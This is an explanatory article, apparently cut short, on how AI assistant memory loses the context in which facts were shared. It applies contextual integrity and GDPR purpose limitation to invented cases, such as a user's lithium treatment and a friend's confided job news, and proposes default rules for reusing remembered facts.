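# Tracking the original sharing context of information in long-term agent memory

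## How agent memory stores facts and loses their sharing context

Long-term memory lets an AI assistant use information from one conversation in later ones. The large language model at the core of an assistant retains nothing by itself between conversations, because it produces each answer from the text that the surrounding software supplies. Developers therefore add a store outside the model, along with software that writes facts into the store and retrieves them when they seem useful. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such a feature, as do many agents, which are systems in which a language model also takes actions through tools, such as searching a calendar or sending an email.

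For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. Seven welcomed an assistant that remembered facts about their disability or body in later conversations, because it spared them from explaining themselves again. But remembered facts also came up in the wrong context. One participant, who kept a separate persona for nutrition, asked in an ordinary chat about going out to dinner with a friend, and the assistant objected that the plan did not fit the participant's diet.

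Most stored facts begin as something a person said in a particular situation. A fact's *sharing context* is who told whom, about whom, for what purpose and on what terms. Its *origin norms* are the expectations at the time about its further use. Memory systems tend to keep the fact but drop most of its sharing context and origin norms.

Two invented disclosures show how agent memory loses sharing context. Maya mentions her lithium treatment while asking her assistant about drug interactions. Lithium is used to treat bipolar disorder, so the remark also hints at a diagnosis. The assistant also talks to other people on Maya's behalf, and Ben tells it in a one-to-one chat that he is leaving his job. The assistant stores both facts in the same memory.

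### From a conversation to the assembled prompt

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, reimplemented twelve memory systems and found that the same four operations describe all of them. In their notation, Mₜ stands for the messages that arrive at step t, H for the state of the store, and qₜ for the current query:

- Eₜ = Extract(Mₜ)
- Δₜ = Manage(Hₜ₋₁, Eₜ)
- Hₜ = Materialize(Hₜ₋₁, Δₜ)
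- Xₜ = Retrieve(qₜ, Hₜ)

The system extracts records E from the messages, computes a set of changes Δ to the store, applies them, and later returns the records X that best match a query. Retrieve takes two inputs, a query and a store. The basic scheme doesn't require inputs for who will read the answer or why the information was originally shared, though a designer could add both.

Extraction usually happens without anyone asking for it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember. They searched for terms such as "remember" or "note that", so they will have missed some requests worded differently, but hardly enough to change the overall result. According to OpenAI's documentation, the system is trained not to store sensitive details unless the user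 asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information in memory. That figure is rougher because a language model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time. Still, Maya should not assume that what she says about her lithium will stay in that chat.

Some memory systems archive the raw messages, while others have a language model write a short summary or break the conversation into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Maya, takes, lithium). *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such extraction step, including a rule headed "De-contextualization" that requires every fact to stand alone. For example, "Melanie: I like art" has to become "Melanie likes art". The model must remove pronouns and replace "tomorrow" with a date. This rule makes sense because a later search may return a single fact without the surrounding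 conversation. The instructions also ask for a tag of two to five words naming the scene, which preserves a little of the situation.

Processing Ben's message the same way produces the memory item (one stored unit of memory) "Ben is leaving his job". The item names Ben but no longer shows whether he said this himself or Ana passed on a rumour, and it omits that he said it in a private chat.

Some researchers argue for keeping more at this stage, mainly to improve answers. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compares selective and generous extraction in three systems and concludes that generous extraction gives the steadier balance, though selective extraction is sometimes slightly better at plain fact lookup. *Eywa* (2026), a memory design, goes further and treats extracted facts as an index over an unchangeable archive of the original messages, on the reasoning that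 no later search can recover a detail that extraction discarded. Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping raw messages, but their results are mixed. With the smaller of two language models, a system that keeps text beat its graph-based counterpart by 34.55 to 27.47 on one benchmark of long conversations and lost by 34.20 to 35.03 on another, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. All these experiments grade how well a system answers, so a system that loses the reason Maya mentioned lithium is penalized only if a question depends on it.

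The next stage is management, often called consolidation. The software links related items, merges repetitive ones, replaces outdated ones and deletes those that seem useless. Suppose the store also holds "Maya has taken up running" and "Maya is behind on her rent". The software might combine all three items into "Maya is a keen runner who is dealing with a mental health condition and money problems". This is a derived memory, an item made from other items, and its three sources came from conversations with different purposes. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term *provenance loss* for cases where summarising or consolidating hides the source, the time or a later correction of a statement. The system can also lose track of whom a fact is about. One participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues did research for clients, and the assistant began to record the clients' details as the participant's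 own, including jobs at organisations where the participant had never worked.

The simplest memory store is a list of sentences. A vector store also keeps a list of numbers for each sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can search by meaning. A graph store represents people and things as points and the relations between them as lines, sometimes with dates for when a relation began and ended. Any of these stores can include a field for an item's purpose or audience (the people allowed to see it), but developers have to add it.

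Few do, according to Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey that covers 435 works. The survey models a stored item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content, a is the authority that lets the item influence an action, c is the scope in which the agent may use it, m is whether and how it may change, and p is its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. The field r links the item to the decisions it influenced, k marks whether the item is evidence, a preference, a commitment or something else, and τ is a timestamp. Ding and colleagues write that most memory systems represent only v explicitly. In practice, several of the systems that Wu's team tested also keep timestamps. Both of the team's conversational benchmarks include questions about time, so developers have had more reason to store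 time than purpose.

Retrieval then picks items by ranking their relevance to the task at hand. The software may match words, compare vectors, follow links in the graph, or ask a language model what to look for. If somebody in a group chat asks who might be free for a project in the autumn, "Ben is leaving his job" is an excellent match.

In the last step, insertion, the software puts the chosen items into the *assembled prompt*, the full text that the model receives for one answer. Many deployed assistants skip the choosing. In the simplest setting that *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes, the prompt is p = [𝓜ᵤ ∥ q], the user's entire set of memories joined to the new query, for example as bullet points. The memory about Maya's lithium then appears in the prompt for every task, with nothing to mark it as different from her taste in music. *Audience-Bound Persistent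 Memory* (Liu, 2026) points out that defences applied after insertion come too late to prevent exposure to the model. Software can still remove a sentence from the reply, but the model has already received the fact, and an acceptable reply does not prove that the prompt was free of it.

### The five parameters of contextual integrity

A theory of what a disclosure consists of helps identify exactly what went missing. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that protecting privacy means gathering and sharing information according to the norms of the setting in which this happens. On this view, privacy differs from secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because that flow is appropriate, but a priest who repeats a confession breaks the norm under which he heard it.

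*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle (the terms under which the information passes). The table lists these parameters for the two disclosures.

| Parameter | Maya's remark | Ben's remark | What a bare stored sentence keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
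| Subject | Maya | Ben | The name |
| Sender | Maya | Ben | Nothing separate from the subject |
| Recipient | Her assistant, and the company running it | Maya's assistant, and through it Maya | Nothing |
| Information type | Medication, and by implication a diagnosis | Employment plans | Recoverable from the wording |
| Transmission principle | For checking drug interactions | Unstated, plausibly in confidence | Nothing |

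The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, "in confidence", "required by law" and "reciprocal". Nissenbaum illustrates its importance with a video camera in a public place. People can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through the camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal, even though any passer-by could have seen the same people. Memory makes a similar change to a remark in a chat. Taheri and colleagues describe how something said once for one task becomes available in all later conversations. Whether their participants disclosed more or less than they would to a person depended largely on whether they were thinking of the assistant, which seemed not to judge them, or the company that held their data.

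Nissenbaum holds that a description is incomplete and ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. She allows shortcuts in narrow settings. Hospital software, for example, can usually assume that the subject is the patient. A general-purpose assistant cannot rely on such a setting, because it uses the same store for questions about medicines, letters to landlords and group chats.

There is a dispute over whether five parameters are enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth, *use*, and Nissenbaum reports being increasingly persuaded, because one company can get another's data by buying that company, even where rules restrict the flow of data between the two. Agent memory is another reason to add it. When an assistant uses the fact that Maya takes lithium to shape its advice to her, the fact may reach no one new, but its use has changed.

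### Three later requests

Some weeks later, Maya hurts her knee while running and asks what she can take for the pain. Ibuprofen is an obvious suggestion, but it is risky with lithium. *Cautions with other medicines*, guidance from Britain's NHS, lists it among the anti-inflammatory painkillers that can change the level of lithium in the blood. A systematic review, *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults*, reports an analysis in which such painkillers raised the level by an average of 0.121 mmol/L, nearly 17% of the therapeutic range. That result comes from older patients and may not carry over to Maya. Medsafe (2017), New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes a 72-year-old woman with poor kidney function who had been stable on lithium and several other medicines. She died of lithium toxicity after she was also given an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Remembering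 that Maya takes lithium therefore protects her, and the agent repeats the fact to the same person who disclosed it.

Then she asks the assistant to write to her landlord about late rent. The lithium may well be relevant, because mentioning a health condition would make a sympathetic letter more persuasive. But the letter would also tell her landlord something she had disclosed only to get an answer about medicines. A relevance score cannot separate this request from the one about her knee. A crude rule that health facts stay in health conversations would not reliably separate them either. It would keep the lithium out of the letter, but if the assistant classified a running injury as sport, it might also leave out the warning about ibuprofen.

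The last request comes from a group chat that includes Ana, who took no part in Ben's conversation with the assistant. She asks for help planning the next few months, and Ben's news could appear in the reply. Ana is one of the *viewers*, the people or agents present in the conversation where the assistant will reply. Ben has less control over the memory than Maya does. It belongs to her assistant, so he may have no way to inspect it, correct it or even learn that it holds anything about him.

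### Provenance, policy and enforcement

Designers have three separate jobs that are easily confused. Provenance records where a fact came from, for instance that Ben wrote it on a given date in a one-to-one chat. Policy sets what may be done with the fact, for instance that only Ben and Maya may see it. Enforcement makes the policy hold, for instance through a check that removes the item before the model receives the assembled prompt.

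A system can have any of these without the others. A perfect record of where Ben's news came from does not stop the assistant from telling Ana. A policy that private remarks stay private doesn't help if the store holds only "Ben is leaving his job", because the software cannot determine that the policy applies. A line in the prompt asking the model to be discreet states a policy but relies on the model to follow it. Strict enforcement can also do harm if the policy is wrong. For example, blocking every health fact would withhold the warning about ibuprofen.

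Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate the information that influenced an agent's action from the evidence that justifies it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. A log of which memories shaped a letter therefore helps an investigator afterwards, but it does not show that the agent was right to use them. Telling people where a fact came from also has limits. One participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain that it was bringing something up because of an earlier remark. That explanation would reassure Maya when she asks about her knee, but it would itself be a disclosure in the letter to her landlord.

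### Why acting agents make the problem harder

An assistant may reuse a fact for a task that the person who shared it did not have in mind. It is debatable whether the norms under which they shared it should still apply, because people also benefit from uses they never foresaw. Getting a system to enforce those norms is partly an engineering problem, and it gets harder once the assistant can take actions.

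A chatbot that answers only its user mostly repeats facts to the person who supplied them, and that person can see when it uses them badly. Taheri and colleagues found that participants mostly reacted to an assistant's failures with annoyance. One participant had told an assistant about getting help from caregivers in the morning. After that, whenever it advised drinking water, it added a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there, and the participant learned to scroll past it.

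When an agent sends Maya's letter to her landlord, she can no longer simply ignore what it wrote. The landlord has received the information, and Maya may never read what was sent in her name. Memory can also affect an action without appearing in any text. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored preference that silently sets the defaults for a tool call, the instruction an agent uses to operate other software. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad memory, and no rollback can remove what the landlord has already learned.

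Agents also deal with more people. *Voice Agents* observes that recognising a speaker's voice does not establish permission to use the memories associated with it. Research on ordinary chat only partly addresses these issues. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, test only conversational assistants and leave agents with tools to future work.

Withholding a fact also does more harm when an agent acts for the user than when a chatbot only answers questions. If Maya asks a chatbot about painkillers, she has a chance to read the answer and remember that she takes lithium before she buys anything. If she tells an agent to order something for her knee, the agent has to check the order against her other medicines, and it can do that only if it is allowed to use what she said weeks earlier about something else.

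## Deciding whether the norms of the original disclosure should bind later use

Maya told her assistant about her lithium to get an answer about drug interactions. She would want it to remember the lithium when she asks about her knee, and she would probably be dismayed to find it in a letter to her landlord. A designer who wants both results has to decide how much the terms of the original disclosure count. There are four obvious rules:

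- The *origin rule*: the assistant may use a fact only in ways that its origin norms allow.
- The *new-situation rule*: the assistant may use a fact in any way that suits the present task and viewers, whatever the original terms were.
- The *double test*: a use has to satisfy both the origin norms and the norms of the new situation.
- The *present-wish rule*: whatever the user wants now overrides both.

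The origin rule permits the uses that the norms of the original disclosure allow, and the new-situation rule permits those that the new situation allows. The double test permits only uses that both allow, and the fourth rule permits whatever the user now wants. An assistant that applies the double test is therefore at least as cautious as one that applies the origin rule or the new-situation rule alone.

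### Is reuse by the same assistant a new flow?

One could argue that Maya's question about her knee needs no rule. Contextual integrity is a standard for flows of information from one party to another. Maya's assistant already has the fact about her lithium, so recalling it creates no new flow. On this view, only the letter and the group chat need a rule, because they involve someone new.

Taheri and colleagues hold that persistence changes the transmission principle. Whether it does depends on what Maya could expect when she spoke, and some people don't expect an assistant to remember. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory, and a substantial group believed that it lasts only for a single chat. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues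 (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered about them. But one participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues tells assistants to remember things and regularly checks what they have stored. For that person, persistence was part of the original terms of sharing, so it didn't change the transmission principle.

Another argument concerns roles. Nissenbaum insists that describing a flow of information should include the recipient's role, because "doctor" implies training and obligations that "Person A" does not. An assistant that checks drug interactions does a pharmacist's work, and one that writes to a landlord does a secretary's. If roles matter, information about lithium shared for the drug check reaches a new recipient when the assistant writes the letter, even though the software is the same. The participant whose assistant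 brought up a diet in a chat about dinner seems to have thought this way, saying "I'm not asking the diet one!" But this argument is weaker than the one about persistence, because pharmacists and secretaries have settled duties and a general-purpose assistant does not.

Reuse by the same assistant is therefore a new information flow if the user expected the remark to be forgotten after the chat, but hardly a new one if the user asked the assistant to remember it. In both cases, reuse raises fewer concerns than passing the fact to a landlord.

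### The origin rule

The origin rule works best for confidences. In *Chain-Link Confidentiality* (2012), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog proposed contracts that would oblige whoever receives a disclosure to protect it and would pass that duty on to each later recipient. He summed up the idea as requiring "our confidants to make sure that their confidants are watching out for us". Pasquale (2014), reviewing the essay in *Good Fences Make Better Data Brokers*, says that containing illicit or inaccurate data requires, at a minimum, tracking each transfer from collector to broker to user. Under such a regime, the assistant could share Ben's news only on the terms on which he gave it, so it would not tell Ana.

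But a chain of duties must begin with a duty on the first recipient, and Ben stated no terms. Offline, courts can infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances of a disclosure. Hartzog, in *Reviving Implied Confidentiality*, observes that this doctrine is almost entirely absent from cases about online relationships, and that the internet lacks the obvious physical cues of a confidence. Ben did give a cue by choosing a one-to-one chat, but that cue is lost when only his sentence is stored.

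The rule also keeps the lithium out of the letter to the landlord. For the question about the knee, the result depends on how someone words the original purpose. "Checking drug interactions" covers a question about painkillers, but an assistant that followed the narrower wording "checking whether lithium is safe with this cold remedy" would ignore the lithium and suggest ibuprofen without a warning. Both wordings could accurately describe what Maya was doing, and the origin rule offers no way to choose between them.

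Holding later use to the original norms also leaves no room for people to change their minds. Maya may decide that her landlord should know about her health. Ben may announce his departure to the whole group a month later, and an assistant that still followed his original terms would keep it secret from people he had already told.

Nissenbaum herself doesn't think that established norms always win. Always resisting practices that break them, she writes, would make contextual integrity an exceedingly conservative theory with no means of judging the norms themselves. The approach of her book *Privacy in Context* (2009), as she summarises it, gives established norms the benefit of the doubt and then compares them with the new practice on three counts:

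- the interests of the people affected
- ethical and political values
- the purposes of the social context, such as curing disease in the case of health care

Sometimes the comparison supports using information in a way that the person it describes doesn't want. She allows that health care may justify giving a patient's details to public health officials against the patient's preference, so that they can contain a disease. By the same reasoning, a warning about ibuprofen serves the purpose for which Maya mentioned lithium, even if Maya was thinking of a different medicine. Making a letter about rent more persuasive is unrelated to that purpose.

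### The new-situation rule

Judging a use by the present situation alone gives the right answer about the knee without any argument over wording, because anyone who recommends a painkiller ought to know what else the person takes. It also catches mistakes that the origin rule misses. For *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 people who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or role-play. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the person had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion advised against anything cold because of an older preference. In both cases the companion used a memory at the wrong moment, without telling anyone else or breaking a promise.

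The rule is less reliable for the letter. Tenants who fall behind on rent often explain why, and illness is a common reason, so the conventions of such letters would allow the assistant to mention Maya's health.

Applying only the norms of the later setting fails completely in the group chat. Friends planning their next few months talk about jobs all the time, and nothing in that conversation marks Ben's news as secret. Only the private chat where he shared the news marks it that way. The same is true of confidences generally. A priest who repeats a confession over dinner may break no rule of dinner conversation, and anyone who looked only at the dinner would find nothing wrong.

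Nissenbaum's work on inferred data might seem to support the new-situation rule. She describes a "data food chain", in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data. She retells the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's story about a priest who mentions that the first person ever to confess to him was a murderer. A guest then says that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this alone. Similarly, the American retailer Target analysed purchases to infer which customers were pregnant.

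Companies commonly assume that permission to hold data extends to anything inferred from it, so that a shop entitled to its sales records is also entitled to whatever it can infer from them. Many people have the opposite intuition, that the norms protecting information about a pregnancy should also protect the record of vitamin purchases that could reveal it. Nissenbaum accepts neither as a general principle. Whether someone reached the information by statistics or by logic does not settle whether its further use is right, and each new flow needs its own evaluation. She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which is dangerous even though its ingredients are harmless.

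The original terms still matter after a system infers something new. Nissenbaum argues that if the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, they still apply when Facebook works it out by analysis. For agent memory, this means that the permission attached to Maya's remark about lithium does not extend to a derived memory such as "Maya has a mental health condition". Stricter treatment can also extend to the information from which something is inferred, as happened with Social Security numbers in the United States once people saw how thieves used them for identity fraud. A landlord who recognises the drug can infer a diagnosis from "lithium", so in that letter the name of the medicine needs as much protection as the diagnosis. In a footnote, Nissenbaum mentions a project to add "origin" to contextual integrity, in case the type of information is no longer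 enough to control where it flows.

### The double test

An assistant that requires a use to pass both sets of norms handles all three requests correctly, as long as it reads "checking drug interactions" broadly. It warns Maya about ibuprofen, leaves her lithium out of the letter and says nothing to Ana. Nissenbaum's 2004 article provides a precedent for combining two kinds of norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that the article separates norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a given setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where that information may go next. In a medical setting, for example, it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary.

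The double test makes an assistant withhold too much, and users may not notice when it leaves something out. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair to get ideas for accessible outings. On a strict reading of the test, an assistant could not use that fact to choose a hotel. Seven of the 12 participants described an assistant that failed to act on information it had or could have had. One had explained their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. Later, when they said they felt unwell, the assistant suggested that they take a walk. A strict double test would count that as correct behaviour, because the person had disclosed the condition only to plan a diet.

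An assistant can interpret the norms of the original disclosure as allowing wider reuse when someone states a practical need than when they name a condition. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction, such as asking it to avoid unnecessary asterisks because they use a screen reader. Such a need applies to every task, so the person probably expects the assistant to keep following the instruction. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a diagnosis, which participants mostly gave for medical questions or as shorthand for a set of needs. An assistant can also ask whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, as European data protection law does, instead of requiring the same purpose.

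### The present-wish rule

Suppose Maya reads a draft of the letter and tells the assistant to add that she takes lithium. The assistant would be wrong to refuse just because she first mentioned the drug for another reason. The person who wanted an iced drink objected to similar behavior by the companion, saying, "He does not respect my current choice."

Unexpressed wishes are harder to follow. If Maya asks for the most persuasive letter possible, she has said what she wants from the letter but nothing about her medication. The assistant could guess her wishes from what other people prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how to learn people's preferences about memory use, warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect, retain or disclose personal information. It adds that preferences learned from many people may not reflect an individual's expectations.

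Even explicit agreement can be poorly informed. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticises privacy notices for assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. That criticism applies to a memory setting that Maya accepted months ago, before she knew what she would tell the assistant or whom it would write to. It applies much less to a sentence in a letter that she reads before it goes out, because she knows her landlord and can see exactly what the letter reveals.

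Following her wishes exactly could also harm her. If she has told the assistant to stop bringing up her medication and then asks what to take for her knee, an assistant that obeyed would not warn her about ibuprofen. It could instead decline to recommend a painkiller and suggest that she ask a pharmacist, which respects her request without putting her at risk.

In the group chat, it's unclear whose wish should count. Ana asks the question, Maya owns the assistant, and Ben supplied the fact. If Maya's wish settles it, she can release Ben's secret with a single instruction. No rule for her assistant would stop her from telling Ana herself, but then she would be choosing to break a confidence. If the assistant mentions the secret unprompted, Maya has no chance to keep it.

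The double test is the best of the four, with two changes. The assistant should interpret the original purpose generously when it is answering only the person who disclosed the fact, and that person should be able to approve wider uses of facts about themselves.

### What users report

People's accounts mostly fit this combination, though many judge the assistant and the company behind it differently. In the study by Taheri and colleagues, six of the 12 participants disclosed more freely to an assistant than to people, while three disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted because they were thinking of the company. One of the six would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver about being blind, because drivers had cancelled after finding out. Another participant, who was quickly rejected for an internship at one of these companies, wondered whether it had looked at their chat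 history. Maya could likewise welcome the warning about ibuprofen and still object to the company keeping a record that she takes lithium.

The interviewer also suggested letting people choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Eight participants discussed the idea and four declined it. One objected that nobody could specify in advance when a fact will be relevant: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." This counts against designs that expect people to list the permitted uses of a fact when they disclose it. Yet the same participant easily named a use to exclude, saying that the assistant for business never needs to know about the diet. People may find it easier to say in advance which uses of a fact to rule out than to foresee every use that might help.

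Software has trouble with this too. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to store a memory by simulating future requests. The system invents one request that the memory should help with, one that it should not affect and one where it might do harm, then compares answers written with and without the memory. The researchers tested it on 1,079 memories from *Characterizing Memory Misalignment in Human-LLM Interaction From User Perspectives* (2026), a study in which users had judged whether each memory should be stored. Of the memories that users had rejected, the system caught 62 of the 108 categorized as false, but only 4 of the 31 categorized as applied in the wrong context. A language model had written the conversations behind the memories, so these results may not carry over to real chats.

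The users rejected 300 of the 1,079 memories (27.8%), mostly because something was wrong with the content. Misapplied context and excessive use of private information together accounted for 42 of the rejections, about one in seven. Users may care more about accuracy than about context, but they were asked whether to store a memory, and people can only object to a later use if they think of it. Maya might well approve "takes lithium" as an accurate and useful memory and still be horrified by the letter.

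None of these studies can show how common an attitude is. Taheri and colleagues caution that two of the three participants who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so the contrast between the groups may partly reflect experience. Their participants also described only the misuses they had noticed, which would exclude silent inferences. Still, a dozen careful interviews can reveal expectations that designers had overlooked and disprove claims about what everyone wants. For example, Guo and colleagues report that one participant wanted to approve each use of a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect and delete what the companion stored. A single policy on asking for permission is unlikely to satisfy them all. Larger surveys exist but cover narrower questions. Taheri and colleagues cite one by Tran and colleagues, in which 300 ChatGPT users judged short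 scenarios and gave more weight to safeguards such as anonymisation than to how trustworthy the recipient was.

### People who never agreed to the user's settings

All of this evidence comes from users talking about their own assistants. Ben never saw Maya's memory settings. When he speaks to her assistant himself, it at least has a record of how he did so. More often, the user supplies a fact about someone else, such as a sister's pregnancy. The user may have heard it in confidence, and the assistant has no record of that conversation.

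In the communication scholar Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory, people regard private information as something they own, and anyone they confide in becomes a co-owner. The co-owners then need shared rules about who else may know, and conflict follows if they never agree on any or if somebody breaks them. Under this theory, Ben's news is partly Maya's to use, so she may stop counting on his help in the autumn, but she cannot decide on her own to share it with Ana. Hartzog's chain of confidentiality would protect Ben just as well, but it describes Maya only as someone with duties and gives little guidance on what she may do with the news herself.

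Guo and colleagues, who draw on Petronio's theory, distinguish permission to retain information, permission to use it and permission to mention it. Ben might accept Maya's assistant remembering his news and using it in her private plans, as long as it never mentions the news to others. But using the news can reveal it even if the assistant never mentions it. If the assistant proposes a schedule to the group in which Ben is suddenly free on weekdays, Ana could infer what happened.

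The problem gets worse when an assistant misrecords who a fact is about. Zhang, Ji and colleagues describe a user who asks for a restaurant for a co-worker who doesn't eat meat. The assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian" and weeks later refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday. With a dietary preference, this error is merely annoying. If the fact were the co-worker's illness, the assistant would also accept the user's permission to share it, when that decision should be the co-worker's.

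Requiring everyone's consent before storing anything about them would be safe but impractical. An assistant could not book that dinner without knowing what the co-worker eats, and nobody expects a human helper to ask the co-worker's permission first. A better default is to let the assistant use such facts for the user's own tasks but not share them with other people, and to be stricter about anything the person seems to have said in confidence.

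### Choosing default rules

Any default depends on the designer knowing what the norms are. Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu object that much research on language models applies contextual integrity superficially. As Taheri and colleagues report the criticism, researchers treat the theory as a checklist, although it is meant to describe norms that grow out of the practices of real communities. This objection is serious for agent memory, because filling in the five parameters for Maya's letter shows that the recipient and the purpose have changed, but not whether her landlord should know about her health. Interviews help with only part of this problem. Participants had detailed views about how an assistant should treat what they tell it, but much vaguer ones about the company behind it, with which they had no comparable relationship.

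Nissenbaum acknowledges that some new practices have no clear precedent and that established norms may simply reflect what powerful people prefer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* warns that in court, the theory's complexity favours well-funded companies over the individuals who sue them. An assistant's developer could likewise exploit the theory by arguing, case by case, that each new use of memory is appropriate. This is a reason to set a few defaults in advance and specify who may change them.

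The defaults below apply the modified double test. The interviews provide some support for the defaults on the user's own information, while the defaults on other people's information rely on arguments by Hartzog and Petronio.

| Kind of fact | Default rule | What may override it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's practical need, such as wheelchair access | Apply it to every task it affects, and tell others only what the task requires | The user limits it or says it no longer applies |
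| The user's preference, such as avoiding cold drinks | Use it when relevant | A different choice by the user now |
| The user's sensitive fact, in a reply that only the user will see | Use it for purposes compatible with the original one, including safety warnings | The user asks the assistant not to use it; if that makes advice unsafe, the assistant declines to give the advice |
| The user's sensitive fact, in a message to someone else | Leave it out | The user approves the actual wording for that recipient |
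| Another person's confidence, such as Ben's news | Reveal it only to the original audience, and don't let plans shown to others hint at it | That person's permission, or their own announcement to the people now present |
| An ordinary fact about another person that the user supplied | Use it for the user's tasks, record whom it concerns and don't volunteer it to others | The user's specific instruction, unless the fact seems confidential |
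| Something the system inferred about a person | Treat it as strictly as if that person had disclosed it, and don't share it | The person it concerns confirms it and agrees to the use |
| A fact whose origin the system doesn't know | Keep it out of anything that others will see | Evidence of where it came from, or a decision by the person it concerns |

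## Checking later use against purpose limitation law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, restricts the reuse of personal data through a rule called purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and, with a few exceptions, may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

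The fullest official guide to the rule is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of European data protection regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board. The opinion interprets the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the central wording has hardly changed. Conaty (2022), in *Subjects' data and GDPR*, notes that there is little newer guidance on compatibility and that the older material may still apply. Neither the opinion nor the rulings below concern AI assistants, so they apply to Maya and Ben only by analogy.

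Suppose both of them live in the EU. Whether the assistant may lawfully reuse what they told it depends on who controls the data, what purpose the company stated, what legal basis it had and whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Health data need a further justification.

### Who is responsible for the memory

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. For a consumer assistant, this is normally the company that runs it, because that company decides what the software extracts and how long to keep the data. If Maya's employer provided the assistant, the employer would usually be the controller, and the AI company would be a *processor* acting on the employer's instructions. The AI company would itself become a controller if it used the memories for its own purposes, such as training a new model.

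The GDPR does not apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. Maya can therefore tell her assistant about Ben's plans, just as she could write about them in a diary, without taking on a company's legal duties. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for household processing, according to recital 18 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble. So Ben can ask the company that provides the assistant for access to the data it holds about him, even though he has never had an account.

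The exemption has limits for Maya too. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish woman who had described her fellow parish workers on a public website. Passing Ben's news to a few friends is probably still a household matter, but Maya could become a controller if she told her agent to post it publicly.

Responsibility for the letter to the landlord is less clear. Maya decided to send it, but the company designed software that searches her memories for useful material. If she dictated the sentence about lithium, the company's role resembles that of an email provider carrying her message. If the assistant added the sentence unprompted, the case for holding the company responsible for that use of her data is much stronger.

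### Is "personalisation" a specific purpose?

The leading recent case on reuse is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022). The Court confirmed that a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly.

How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the situation. The Article 29 Working Party considers a short explanation enough for a boutique that mails a paper catalogue to 200 customers and uses their addresses for nothing else. A large online retailer that uses complex analytics to tailor its offers has to explain much more, including how it profiles people. An assistant that extracts facts from conversations and combines them is more like the retailer.

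The Working Party also gives examples of purposes that are usually too vague, including "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience". "Personalisation" isn't on its list, but is at least as vague. It could mean remembering that Maya likes short answers, mentioning her health in letters or choosing which adverts she sees.

A company can still state a broad purpose if it breaks that purpose down into specific ones. The Working Party accepts an overall purpose that covers several related operations, as long as the controller doesn't use it to justify activities only remotely related to the original purpose. For an assistant, the overall purpose might be to use the user's earlier requests to answer later ones. The company would specify separately whether it also uses memories in messages to other people, in training or in advertising.

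The Working Party says that if a company's stated purpose is unclear or misleading, the actual purposes have to be reconstructed from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. So a company that wrote only "personalisation" could not decide afterwards that the word had always included advertising.

### The legal basis and the limits of consent

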